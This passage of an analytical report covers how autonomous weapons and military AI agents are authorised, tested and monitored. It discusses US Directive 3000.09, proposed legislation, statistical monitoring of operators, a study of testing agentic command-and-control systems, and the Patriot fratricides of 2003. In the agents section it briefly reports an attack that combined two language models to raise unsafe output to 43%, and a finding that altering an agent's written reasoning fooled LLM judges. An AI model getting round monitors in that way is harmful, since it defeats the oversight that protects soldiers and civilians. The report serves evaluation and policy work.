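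There may also be no safe action for the system to fall back on. Holding fire protects people on the ground when a drone has not reliably identified its target, but on a ship with a missile approaching, it may lead to the crew's deaths.

Simple monitors can still control where and when the software operates. A monitor using a light sensor and a map could hide the software's flags over woodland at dusk, where it performs worst. This would support the claim that the team stops using the software outside its envelope, without relying on the operator to notice the dusk. On an armed system, a monitor could likewise stop an attack that goes beyond its permitted area or time, but it could not prevent an attack on the wrong vehicle within those limits.

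### Which US weapons need senior approval

The main US rules on authorising autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to several news reports, these rules do not ban such weapons.

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

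Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only equipment
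- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and trained operators. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

The directive could treat the same vehicle-recognition software, with the same error rate, in three different ways. If the software runs on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, the directive does not cover it. If it suggests targets for a weapon and an operator selects each one, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If the weapon selects vehicles by itself, three senior officials must approve it. An over-reliant operator who accepts 80% of false flags still counts as selecting the targets, so her weapon stays exempt. This is probably the directive's most serious weakness for human-machine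 teams, although the directive requires every covered weapon to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

The two reviews ask for different things:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
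| **Human judgement** | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| **Failures** | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone monitors changes in use |
| **Testing** | Plans exist | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
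| **Correction** | No separate item | Tests show that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| **Law** | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the earlier review, officials also check that the design keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop the attack or ask the operator.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. They could approve a system after 59 trials without a failure or insist on 2,995. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also open to interpretation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level differs between weapons, types of warfare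 and even functions within one weapon.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the policy does not cover the science and technology phase. A service can therefore build and try out an experimental weapon without senior approval, but putting the prototype into operational use counts as fielding.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. This rule is sensible, but retraining makes it hard to apply. The directive calls for software that programmers can change quickly, and every change raises the question of whether the original approval still covers the weapon.

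The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the two approvals and the checks that go with them, so the weapon must still meet the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

Outsiders can see little of how these reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the department about how it was carrying them out. Congress has since required the department to report more to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report annually on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, and notify Congress of waivers.

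### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), part of a wider push for faster military use of AI. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

The deadline passed on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the latest public text is from 2023 and outsiders cannot tell what the update changes. The department might have issued a revision without publicity, because its 30-day duty is to inform the defence committees, not the public.

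The case for updating the directive is reasonable. CSIS argues that software now links the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, and that the department should treat this sequence as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a gap because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the directive over starting again. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that innovation can make a policy outdated within six months.

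Some supporters of revision complain instead that the rules impede autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department read the 2012 version as a barrier to autonomous systems in practice, and the 2023 revision aimed mainly to make the policy clearer. Removing barriers could exempt more weapons from senior review, whereas treating the whole sequence as a weapon could extend that review to target-suggesting software.

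A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to the Secretary of Defense. Gallego (2026) warned that an update which weakened safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or local civilians. Host countries might then restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse these risks.

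In the letter, Gallego asked the department six questions about friendly fire, enemy plans to exploit incidents, the balance between speed and resistance to manipulation, safeguards for civilians, briefings for allies, and staff assigned to limit civilian harm. His questions covered not only weapons but also software that recommends targets, for which the existing review is least thorough. He wanted answers by 26 June but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS, about a week after sending the letter.

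Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military does have that incentive, though it is weaker for failures that are rare or mainly hurt other people.

A department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities, but the directive provides for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. NOTUS was also mistaken in reporting that the directive does not cover the testing of AI. The directive requires rigorous developmental and operational tests of any AI in these weapons, although it leaves the methods to other documents.

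### Putting the rules into law

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also published *Hands on the Trigger*, calls for a statute in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It objects that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went some way towards this in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review into law and set out in more detail what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of its target-selection data and logic. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour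 and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

These are more useful than another general phrase because a tester can check whether an operator can stop a weapon in time, but they set no standard for how well the operator must judge its targets. The draft also makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

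The House version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, but it was broader in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision requiring guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force. That would cover the software whose operator formally selects every target. A law passed for the previous year also helps because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, it requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, whether or not they are part of a weapon.

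On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed from the two versions of the bill, which was not yet law. The committee's announcement did not mention the Senate's framework, so it may not have survived the negotiations. In the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and on research and testing include autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, but no section headed as a general framework for autonomous weapons. Such a section could still appear in a later title.

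### How British and NATO rules differ

Directive 3000.09 starts from what a weapon does, while the British directive, JSP 936, starts from the ethical risk that remains. JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, so it would cover the vehicle-recognition software even if the drone were unarmed.

| | US Directive 3000.09 | UK JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI throughout defence |
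| **What sends a decision upwards** | The weapon selects and engages targets by itself | The ethical risk that remains |
| **Who decides at the top** | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary or ministers |
| **How a project might avoid senior scrutiny** | By saying that an operator selects the targets | By rating its own risk too low |

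The British approach suits human-machine teams better, because a project has to consider the harm an over-reliant operator might do even if she makes every decision. But it depends on an honest estimate of the risk by people who may want to keep approval at their own level. The American test is cruder but easier for an outsider to check. A service could sensibly use both, sending a system to senior officials if it selects its own targets or its remaining risk is high.

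NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, are more general. They call for appropriate judgement and care and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply", as quoted by The Cove. They set no approval steps and leave certification to established NATO or national procedures, so two allies could both endorse the principles and reach different decisions about the same drone.

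### Widening authority in stages

Staged licensing is an option between banning a system and approving it for every use. Officials permit a narrow use first and widen it as evidence accumulates. Test pilots have long approached new aircraft this way, starting at moderate speeds and altitudes and extending the limits flight by flight.

A licence for the vehicle-recognition software might have four stages:

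| Stage | What the software may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| **Shadow** | Run on real flights while nobody sees its flags | Developmental tests |
| **Adviser by day** | Show flags to operators over desert in daylight | Shadow results that match the tests, and an operator trial with planted errors |
| **Adviser at dusk** | Show flags over desert at dusk as well | Separate shadow flights and operator trials at dusk |
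| **Dispatcher** | Send the drone for a second look without asking | Results for the flags alone, with no operator correcting them |

Using the flags to choose targets needs its own assurance case and legal review, because it is a different use with far worse consequences rather than a fifth stage.

The evidence for the dispatcher stage is easy to misread, because a record of safe teamwork supports continuing that teamwork but is much weaker evidence that the machine is safe by itself. In the earlier trial, the careful operator rejected 80% of the false flags, so only 18 of 90 got through. A unit that counted only confirmed objects might see those 18 mistakes, conclude that the software was doing well and remove the operator. It would then have to deal with all 90 false flags.

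Repeated attempts also make it more likely that substandard software will pass a test by luck. Suppose a version that falls just short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers submit three such versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. Officials should therefore ask how many versions have already failed.

The licence should list the events that will narrow it again, for example two missed columns in 20 flights or the fitting of a new camera. Commanders who depend on a system will be reluctant to give it up, and a rule written beforehand is easier to enforce than a judgement made under pressure.

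Directive 3000.09 partly allows for staged licensing, since each approval covers particular missions, environments and targets. But a substantial extension has to go back to senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A service that expects to want approval for woodland and towns eventually therefore has a reason to ask for everything at the start, when it has the least evidence. A quicker review for each planned extension would weaken that incentive.

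### What a signature proves

A signed authorisation shows that a particular official permitted a particular version of a system for a stated use and accepted the remaining risk. The signature gives investigators someone to question and gives the official a reason to read the evidence, but it does not make the system itself safer.

How much other people can learn from an official's signature depends on how often she refuses to sign. Suppose services submit 100 systems, of which 80 are fit for use. If the official signs everything, a signed system has an 80% chance of being fit, the same as any submitted system. If she rejects 15 of the unfit systems and mistakenly rejects eight fit ones, she signs for 72 fit systems and five unfit ones, and the chance rises to about 94%. Outsiders who do not know how often officials refuse, or why, cannot tell how much confidence a signature justifies. Congress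 could ask for this information in the annual report on approvals.

The Nimrod's safety case was complete but left serious risks unresolved. An official who signs off a system for use should therefore be able to name the worst remaining doubts and explain why they are acceptable for that use, because otherwise her signature shows only that the paperwork was complete.

### Who answers for a fault the operator could not see

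Suppose the service does use the software to suggest targets, an operator confirms a suggested target that looks like a tank, and the strike destroys a civilian lorry. The department official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Software cannot be held responsible, but the official's statement does not settle which of these people should be.

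It is unfair to blame someone for a fault they could neither have known about nor done anything about. But operators are easy to blame because they were the last to handle the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Investigators can test what the operator could have noticed by showing the same picture, with the same flag and at the same pace, to 20 other trained operators. If 18 of them also confirm it, the fault lies mainly in what the service gave her to work with. If only two do, her own judgement or training needs a closer look. Trials with planted errors may have shown before the system entered service that operators would miss such errors, in which case the officials who authorised it knew, or should have known,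 about the problem.

Responsibility then moves back to the people who had the knowledge and the power to act:

- A developer answers for a fault it knew about and did not report.
- A reviewer answers for accepting a claim that the evidence did not support.
- The authorising official answers for the doubts she accepted. If nobody had tested decoys and the assurance case said so, she took that risk on the service's behalf.
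- The commander answers for using the system outside its envelope, or for giving the operator three seconds to check a flag that needed fifteen.
- The training organisation answers for habits it taught, such as the Patriot crews' trust in their system.

Several people may share responsibility for harm caused by a system. Sometimes nobody is to blame, because everyone acted reasonably and no sensible test would have found the fault. The state is still answerable under international law for what its armed forces do, and it can investigate, compensate the victims and withdraw the system without finding an individual at fault.

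In the United States, a signature can also move legal responsibility from the manufacturer to the government. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a military helicopter, a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. This rule is hard to apply to learned software, because nobody can specify precisely how it should recognise a tank. The duty to warn still makes sense, and officials can strengthen it by requiring developers to disclose every failed version and every known weakness before anyone signs.

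All of this depends on records. To trace a mistake back from the operator, investigators need the image she saw, the software version, the flag the system raised, the time she had and the limits in force that day. The Senate committee's proposal to record target-selection data and logic would provide some of these records. The service would also have to record what was on the operator's screen and how long she looked at it.

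## Keeping the evidence valid after fielding

An official authorises a system based on tests of one version under the conditions of the time, but the software, the conditions and the operators' behaviour change after fielding. Developers retrain the vehicle-recognition software on woodland images, and it gets worse over desert. The unit fits a new camera, or the dust season begins, and the pictures no longer resemble those in the tests. The enemy learns to park tanks beside farm buildings. The unit moves to a district where military vehicles are much rarer, so a larger share of the flags are wrong. After months of mostly correct flags, the operators stop checking them closely.

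Only the retraining gives the software a new version number, so a service that retests only when the version changes will miss the other changes.

In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense advises testers to keep checking for gradual or sudden changes in performance after fielding. When developers deliberately change a model, testers may have to update their images and performance measures as well as repeat the old tests. Programmes therefore have to keep paying for test teams and facilities that would shrink or close once an ordinary weapon entered service.

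### Triggers, owners and expiry dates

Keeping the evidence valid takes five steps:

1. Record the tested configuration.
2. Decide in advance which changes will trigger retesting.
3. Monitor both the machine and the operator.
4. Limit or withdraw use when a result crosses a threshold.
5. Give each important claim in the assurance case an owner and an expiry date.

The recorded configuration should include everything that affected the results. For the vehicle-recognition team, that means the software version, camera and flagging threshold, but also the operators' training, the pace of work, how common military vehicles were and how the enemy hid them. Without this record, nobody can tell whether conditions have changed.

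The next steps might produce a register like this one, with invented periods:

| Claim | Owner | Retest early if | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software flags at least 85% of military vehicles over desert by day | Head of the test team | Developers retrain it, the unit changes camera or the enemy changes its camouflage | After six months |
| Operators accept no more false flags than in the trial | Training officer | The display or the pace of work changes | After three months |
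| The team stops using the software outside its envelope | Unit commander | The unit gets a new task or moves to new terrain | At the end of each deployment |
| Commanders do not treat unflagged ground as clear | Chief of staff | Someone orders a move on the basis of unflagged ground | When the staff rotates |

The register needs expiry dates as well as triggers, to cover changes that nobody notices. Permission to use the software should lapse when the claim expires; otherwise the date is only a reminder. A commander in the middle of a battle may have good reason to extend an expired claim, but she should then sign for the added risk. Owners need the money and authority to order a retest.

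DoD's manual on operational testing already requires part of this. A programme manager must set the criteria that will trigger testing after fielding, and the test strategy must include a monitoring plan and list the measures that testers will re-evaluate. But its reasons for re-evaluating them are new sensors, new data, new data feeds and a changing threat, so a project that copied only these reasons would monitor the machine but not the people working with it.

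The manual also tells test organisations to support automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to earlier versions or safer modes. Returning to an earlier version is a good response to a bad update, but it doesn't help when new camouflage deceives both versions. The unit then has to restrict the software to places where it still works or switch it off.

### Monitoring the machine without knowing the answers

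Unlike testers, a unit in the field does not know what its images contain, so it cannot calculate how many vehicles the software misses, but it can count how many objects the software flags. Suppose the software usually flags 180 of every 1,000 objects, and one week it flags 120 of 1,000. The expected standard deviation is about 12, so the fall of 60 is about five standard deviations and almost certainly not due to chance.

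With the usual rate of false flags, two different situations could produce the count of 120. The enemy may have withdrawn most of its vehicles, leaving 25 among the 1,000 objects. Or all 100 may still be there, and the software now finds 30 of them instead of 90.

To tell whether the software is failing or the enemy has left, an analyst can inspect 100 of the objects that the software did not flag. If the software is failing, she should find about eight military vehicles. If the enemy has left, she will usually find none. Some of the checks should use closer images from another drone, because camouflage that deceives the software may also deceive an analyst looking at the same picture.

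### When an operator accepts more false flags

The unit can monitor its operators more directly, because in exercises instructors plant false flags and know the right answers. Suppose an operator used to accept 20% of the planted false flags. After a software update, she accepts 32 out of 100. If her underlying rate were still 20%, the number accepted would vary between sessions with a standard deviation of

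√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.

The rise of 12 percentage points is therefore three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a result this high in about three in 1,000 sessions, so the unit should investigate.

This calculation treats the old rate of 20% as exactly known. If it came from only 100 earlier flags, the standard deviation of the difference between the two results is about 6 points, and the rise is slightly less than two standard deviations. Instructors should measure the starting rate with many more flags than they use in each later check. They should also compare each later result with that starting rate rather than with the previous session, because an operator who moves from 20% to 23%, 26%, 29% and 32% never rises by as much as one standard deviation between sessions.

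A lower threshold for investigating an operator catches more real declines but raises more false alarms. A unit that checks 50 operators every month holds 600 sessions a year. If no operator had changed, a threshold of 32 accepted flags would produce about two false alarms a year, and a threshold of 28 about 20. But an operator whose underlying acceptance rate had risen to 32% would reach the higher threshold in only about half of her sessions, and the lower one in five in six. Where a missed decline could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle, 20 unnecessary investigations a year seem acceptable.

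The result does not show why the operator accepts more false flags. The new version may raise flags that are harder to reject, or raise so many that she has less time for each. She may also have slipped into the habit of accepting flags, at about the time of the update. Three further sessions could help to separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Further session | Result that would support it |
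|---|---|---|
| Software | She uses the old version at the present pace | She accepts about 20% again |
| Workload | She uses the new version at a slower pace | She accepts about 20% again |
| Habit | Newly trained operators use the new version at the present pace | They accept about 20% |

How often she accepts correct flags is another clue. If she still accepts 95% of them, her d′, which measures how well she tells correct flags from false ones, has fallen from about 2.5 to 2.1. Harder flags or less time would cause such a drop. If she now accepts 98% of correct flags, her d′ has hardly changed and she has become more willing to accept both correct and false flags.

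The unit should act while it looks for the cause, because at the new rate the operator would pass on about 29 of the software's 90 false flags, up from 18. In the meantime, the unit can go back to the old version or have a second operator check the flags she confirms.

### AI agents and the Agent Network programme

All this assumes that someone can describe the tested configuration and tell when the system no longer matches it. That is much harder with an AI agent, which combines a model, usually a large language model, with software that lets it remember, use tools such as databases, and work through many steps towards a goal.

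In June 2026 the US military launched a large programme of this kind, Agent Network, which is one of seven "pace-setting" projects in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the programme's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department's AI office leads the programme with the US Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The suppliers include Lumbra and Palantir. Palantir's technology also underlies the Maven Smart System, the department's main software for analysing battlefield data.

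The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. It did not say what the tests would measure or how long their results would remain valid. Its manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, so it does not cover agents built on large language models. The department also aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to repeat tests.

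Whether anyone could keep such a promise is the subject of Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight:

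| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's behaviour into classes, know what inputs it will receive, and list the tools and platforms it will connect to |
| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and the system's objective stays the same |
| Composability | Parts that passed their tests behave predictably when joined |
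| Supervisability | A person understands the system well enough, and has enough time and authority, to stop it |

In their view, the weak point is the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Even if an agent passes every test the rules require, there may be no good reason to expect it to behave the same way in the field.

#### Specifiability

Testers usually group similar cases and try a few from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends where to send units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and it also proposes reassigning the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same group, try the harmless one and never test the other.

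Agents also choose their own inputs. For example, an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea decides which ship and aircraft sensors to query. If testers change the weather and the agent then queries different sensors, the testers cannot easily tell which change made the picture worse.

The list of connections can grow after testing too. When another country joins a coalition and links its own agent to the shared system, it brings different rules of engagement and a different chain of authority, so the system is not quite the one that was tested. Military software can also spread quickly. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Each such expansion could give agents new data and tools.

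#### Stability

Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake. The agent uses the result of each step in the next, so small early differences can grow. Testers then have to assess both each plan and how much the plans vary.

Memory makes the problem worse because the formula for failure-free trials assumes independent trials of an unchanging system. An agent with a memory starts trial 200 with whatever it retained from the first 199. Testers can erase the memory before each trial, but then the agent they test differs from the one in service.

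The naval agent shows how test evidence can become invalid without any visible change. At the end of a watch, the agent passes its picture of the situation to the next officer, including inferences it drew from earlier observations. The officer cannot tell the inferences from the observations. The inferences also affect what the agent does next, although they did not exist when testers examined it. Because the software has not changed, the usual procedures do not prompt a retest. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the evidence valid but remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

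An agent's objective can shift as well. Suppose an agent that coordinates several levels of command moves a bridge crossing to the top of its priorities. Reviewers can't tell from the new list alone whether the agent responded correctly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted.

#### Composability

A planning agent might delegate supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each plan could be sound on its own, yet the three might assume different timetables or different positions for the same forces. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this fault, because it arises only when the planning agent combines the plans. Staff officers used to catch such contradictions in conversations that the new arrangement removes.

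Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models. Each model produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by using them together. The attack was deliberate and took place outside any military system, so the experiment doesn't provide a failure rate for command and control. It does show that models that rarely produce unsafe output separately can do so much more often when combined.

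#### Supervisability

The agent that recommends where to send units produces new proposals whenever the situation changes, so the officer who approves them has the most to check, and the least time to check it, when the fighting is heaviest. If she approves nearly everything, the agent is in effect making the decisions. A high approval rate can mean the agent has become very good or that approval has become routine. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when officers reject a proposal and why.

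### The narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They think testers could still support four narrower kinds of claim if the methods mature.

One way to keep the evidence valid is to limit the agent to a defined role and context, such as proposing supply routes in one theatre. Developers of self-driving cars similarly list the roads, speeds and weather for which they designed a car. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance because the enemy is trying to create conditions not on the list.

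Another claim is that evaluators can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. To do this, they would check the record of every step the agent took, including which tools it used and in what order. Reading these records takes so long that researchers have tried using language models as judges. In one experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certifying a system.

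Testers can also support a claim that software checks high-consequence actions against precise rules before they happen. For example, a rule might block any reassignment of a screening unit until the commander approves it. Like run-time assurance, this approach is limited because nobody can write an equally precise rule for "carry out the commander's intent".

The remaining claim is that results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. To test this, testers run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. They can then tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, although an agent with a good average may still be very erratic on some tasks.

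Some of this work has to continue in service. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when certified, and periodically giving it a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives. If the two begin to behave differently, the fielded agent's accumulated memory may be the cause. The comparison does not show which is right, since the fielded agent may have learned something useful. But the frozen copy provides a fixed reference, whereas a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline.

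They also suggest borrowing change-control plans from the regulation of medical devices. Under such a plan, the authority approves a limited range of future changes in advance, and anything outside that range needs a new review. Nobody yet knows how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger retesting or withdrawal. For now, any threshold for Agent Network will be partly a guess, so its owner should review it after each exercise.

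### Why the study leaves human supervision largely unassessed

Richard and colleagues derive ten claims about specifiability, stability and composability that an assurance case could include. They derive none for supervisability, where they examine only the channel through which people instruct the agents. Supervision depends on the person and the system together, so evidence about it has to come from experiments with people, which their review did not cover. They add that testers need to know how well an agent performs to judge whether an operator relies on it appropriately, and that baseline does not yet exist for agents.

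Both reasons are sound, but the omission leaves the largest gap in the evidence for the department's firmest promise, that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. Testers can start to fill that gap before they have a complete baseline. They could plant a few plainly bad options among an agent's proposals, such as an attack without a screening force, and count how many the staff catch in the time available. Subtler errors would be harder to use because experienced officers may disagree about which plan is best.

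Richard and colleagues inferred most of the problems they report from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing a military agent. They used public documents, so they may have missed better methods in classified programmes. Many of the remedies come from recent papers, and nobody has tried them in command and control. The study gives good reason to ask what evidence supports Agent Network, but it does not show that Agent Network is unsafe.

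### Does continuous testing let immature systems into service?

If testing never ends, officials can always field a system now and promise the missing evidence later. The US Air Force office that buys command-and-control systems, DAF PEO C3BM, has announced a strategy of deploying capabilities rapidly even when it does not consider them perfect. A system is hard to withdraw once it is in use. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people use Maven. An official who found a serious fault in software that widely used would have to weigh the fault against the disruption of switching the software off. Soldiers and civilians may also suffer from faults that a longer trial would have found.

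Supporters of continuous testing can reply that some evidence exists only in use. Trials before fielding cannot show how an enemy will respond to a system, what an agent will have in its memory after a year of operations, or how operators will behave once the system is routine. A service that required this evidence first could never field a system. The Pentagon's operational-test office, DOT&E (2024), accordingly made it a goal to test systems "built to change over time" throughout their lives. GAO also recommended iterative testing with continuing user input. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the department planned to revise its policies on weapon testing by the end of the year.

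The reply justifies testing after fielding, but not skipping tests that were possible before. For each missing piece of evidence, officials should ask whether they could have obtained it without depending on the system. They can measure how many planted errors operators accept, or how much an agent's plans vary, before any commander relies on the results. They can measure the enemy's response only after fielding, so they should gather that evidence while the system has little authority. Agent Network could begin with a shadow stage, in which evaluators compare the agents' options with the staffs' own.

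Continuous testing also protects people only if someone has the means to do it and the authority to act on the results. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official was not directly involved in Agent Network and was speaking of agents across the department, where offices are encouraging people to build their own. The department should not field an agent on the promise of later evidence if nobody will be monitoring it to collect that evidence.

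## What failures do to confidence inside armed forces

Monitoring will eventually reveal a serious failure, and an armed force must then decide how much to keep relying on the system. That decision depends on what people think went wrong, and investigators of the same event often disagree. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. British and American investigators explained the losses differently, and their explanations implied different fixes.

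### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

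The symbol was wrong because Patriot's computer used very broad classification criteria. They drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent matched them. The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew could do little to check the symbol. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio signal, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used, although the IFF might not have answered that query either if it had no power. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach battalion headquarters by radio through a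 neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

They could also have waited, and the board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The rules of engagement also allowed them to fire in self-defence. Razin and Alexander judged that the Patriot crews had the time and means to examine the tracks, but that seems too optimistic in this case.

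According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed on both points but considered the IFF fault only one of eight contributory factors. Repairing transponders would address the American explanation, while the British one would also require rewriting Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training.

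### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the batteries stayed in that mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems.

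On 2 April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready to prepare for an engagement. As soon as one launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker but found and hit an F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

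The precaution had created a new way to fail, because an order to get ready was now in effect an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had changed how people and machine worked together without first testing the change with operators.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In it, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account explains more, since Central Command did not explain in its summary how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. The two accounts may overlap. If the same interference misled both batteries, their agreement was no more independent than agreement between an operator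 and software that both used the same blurred photograph.

According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

### Who lost confidence in Patriot

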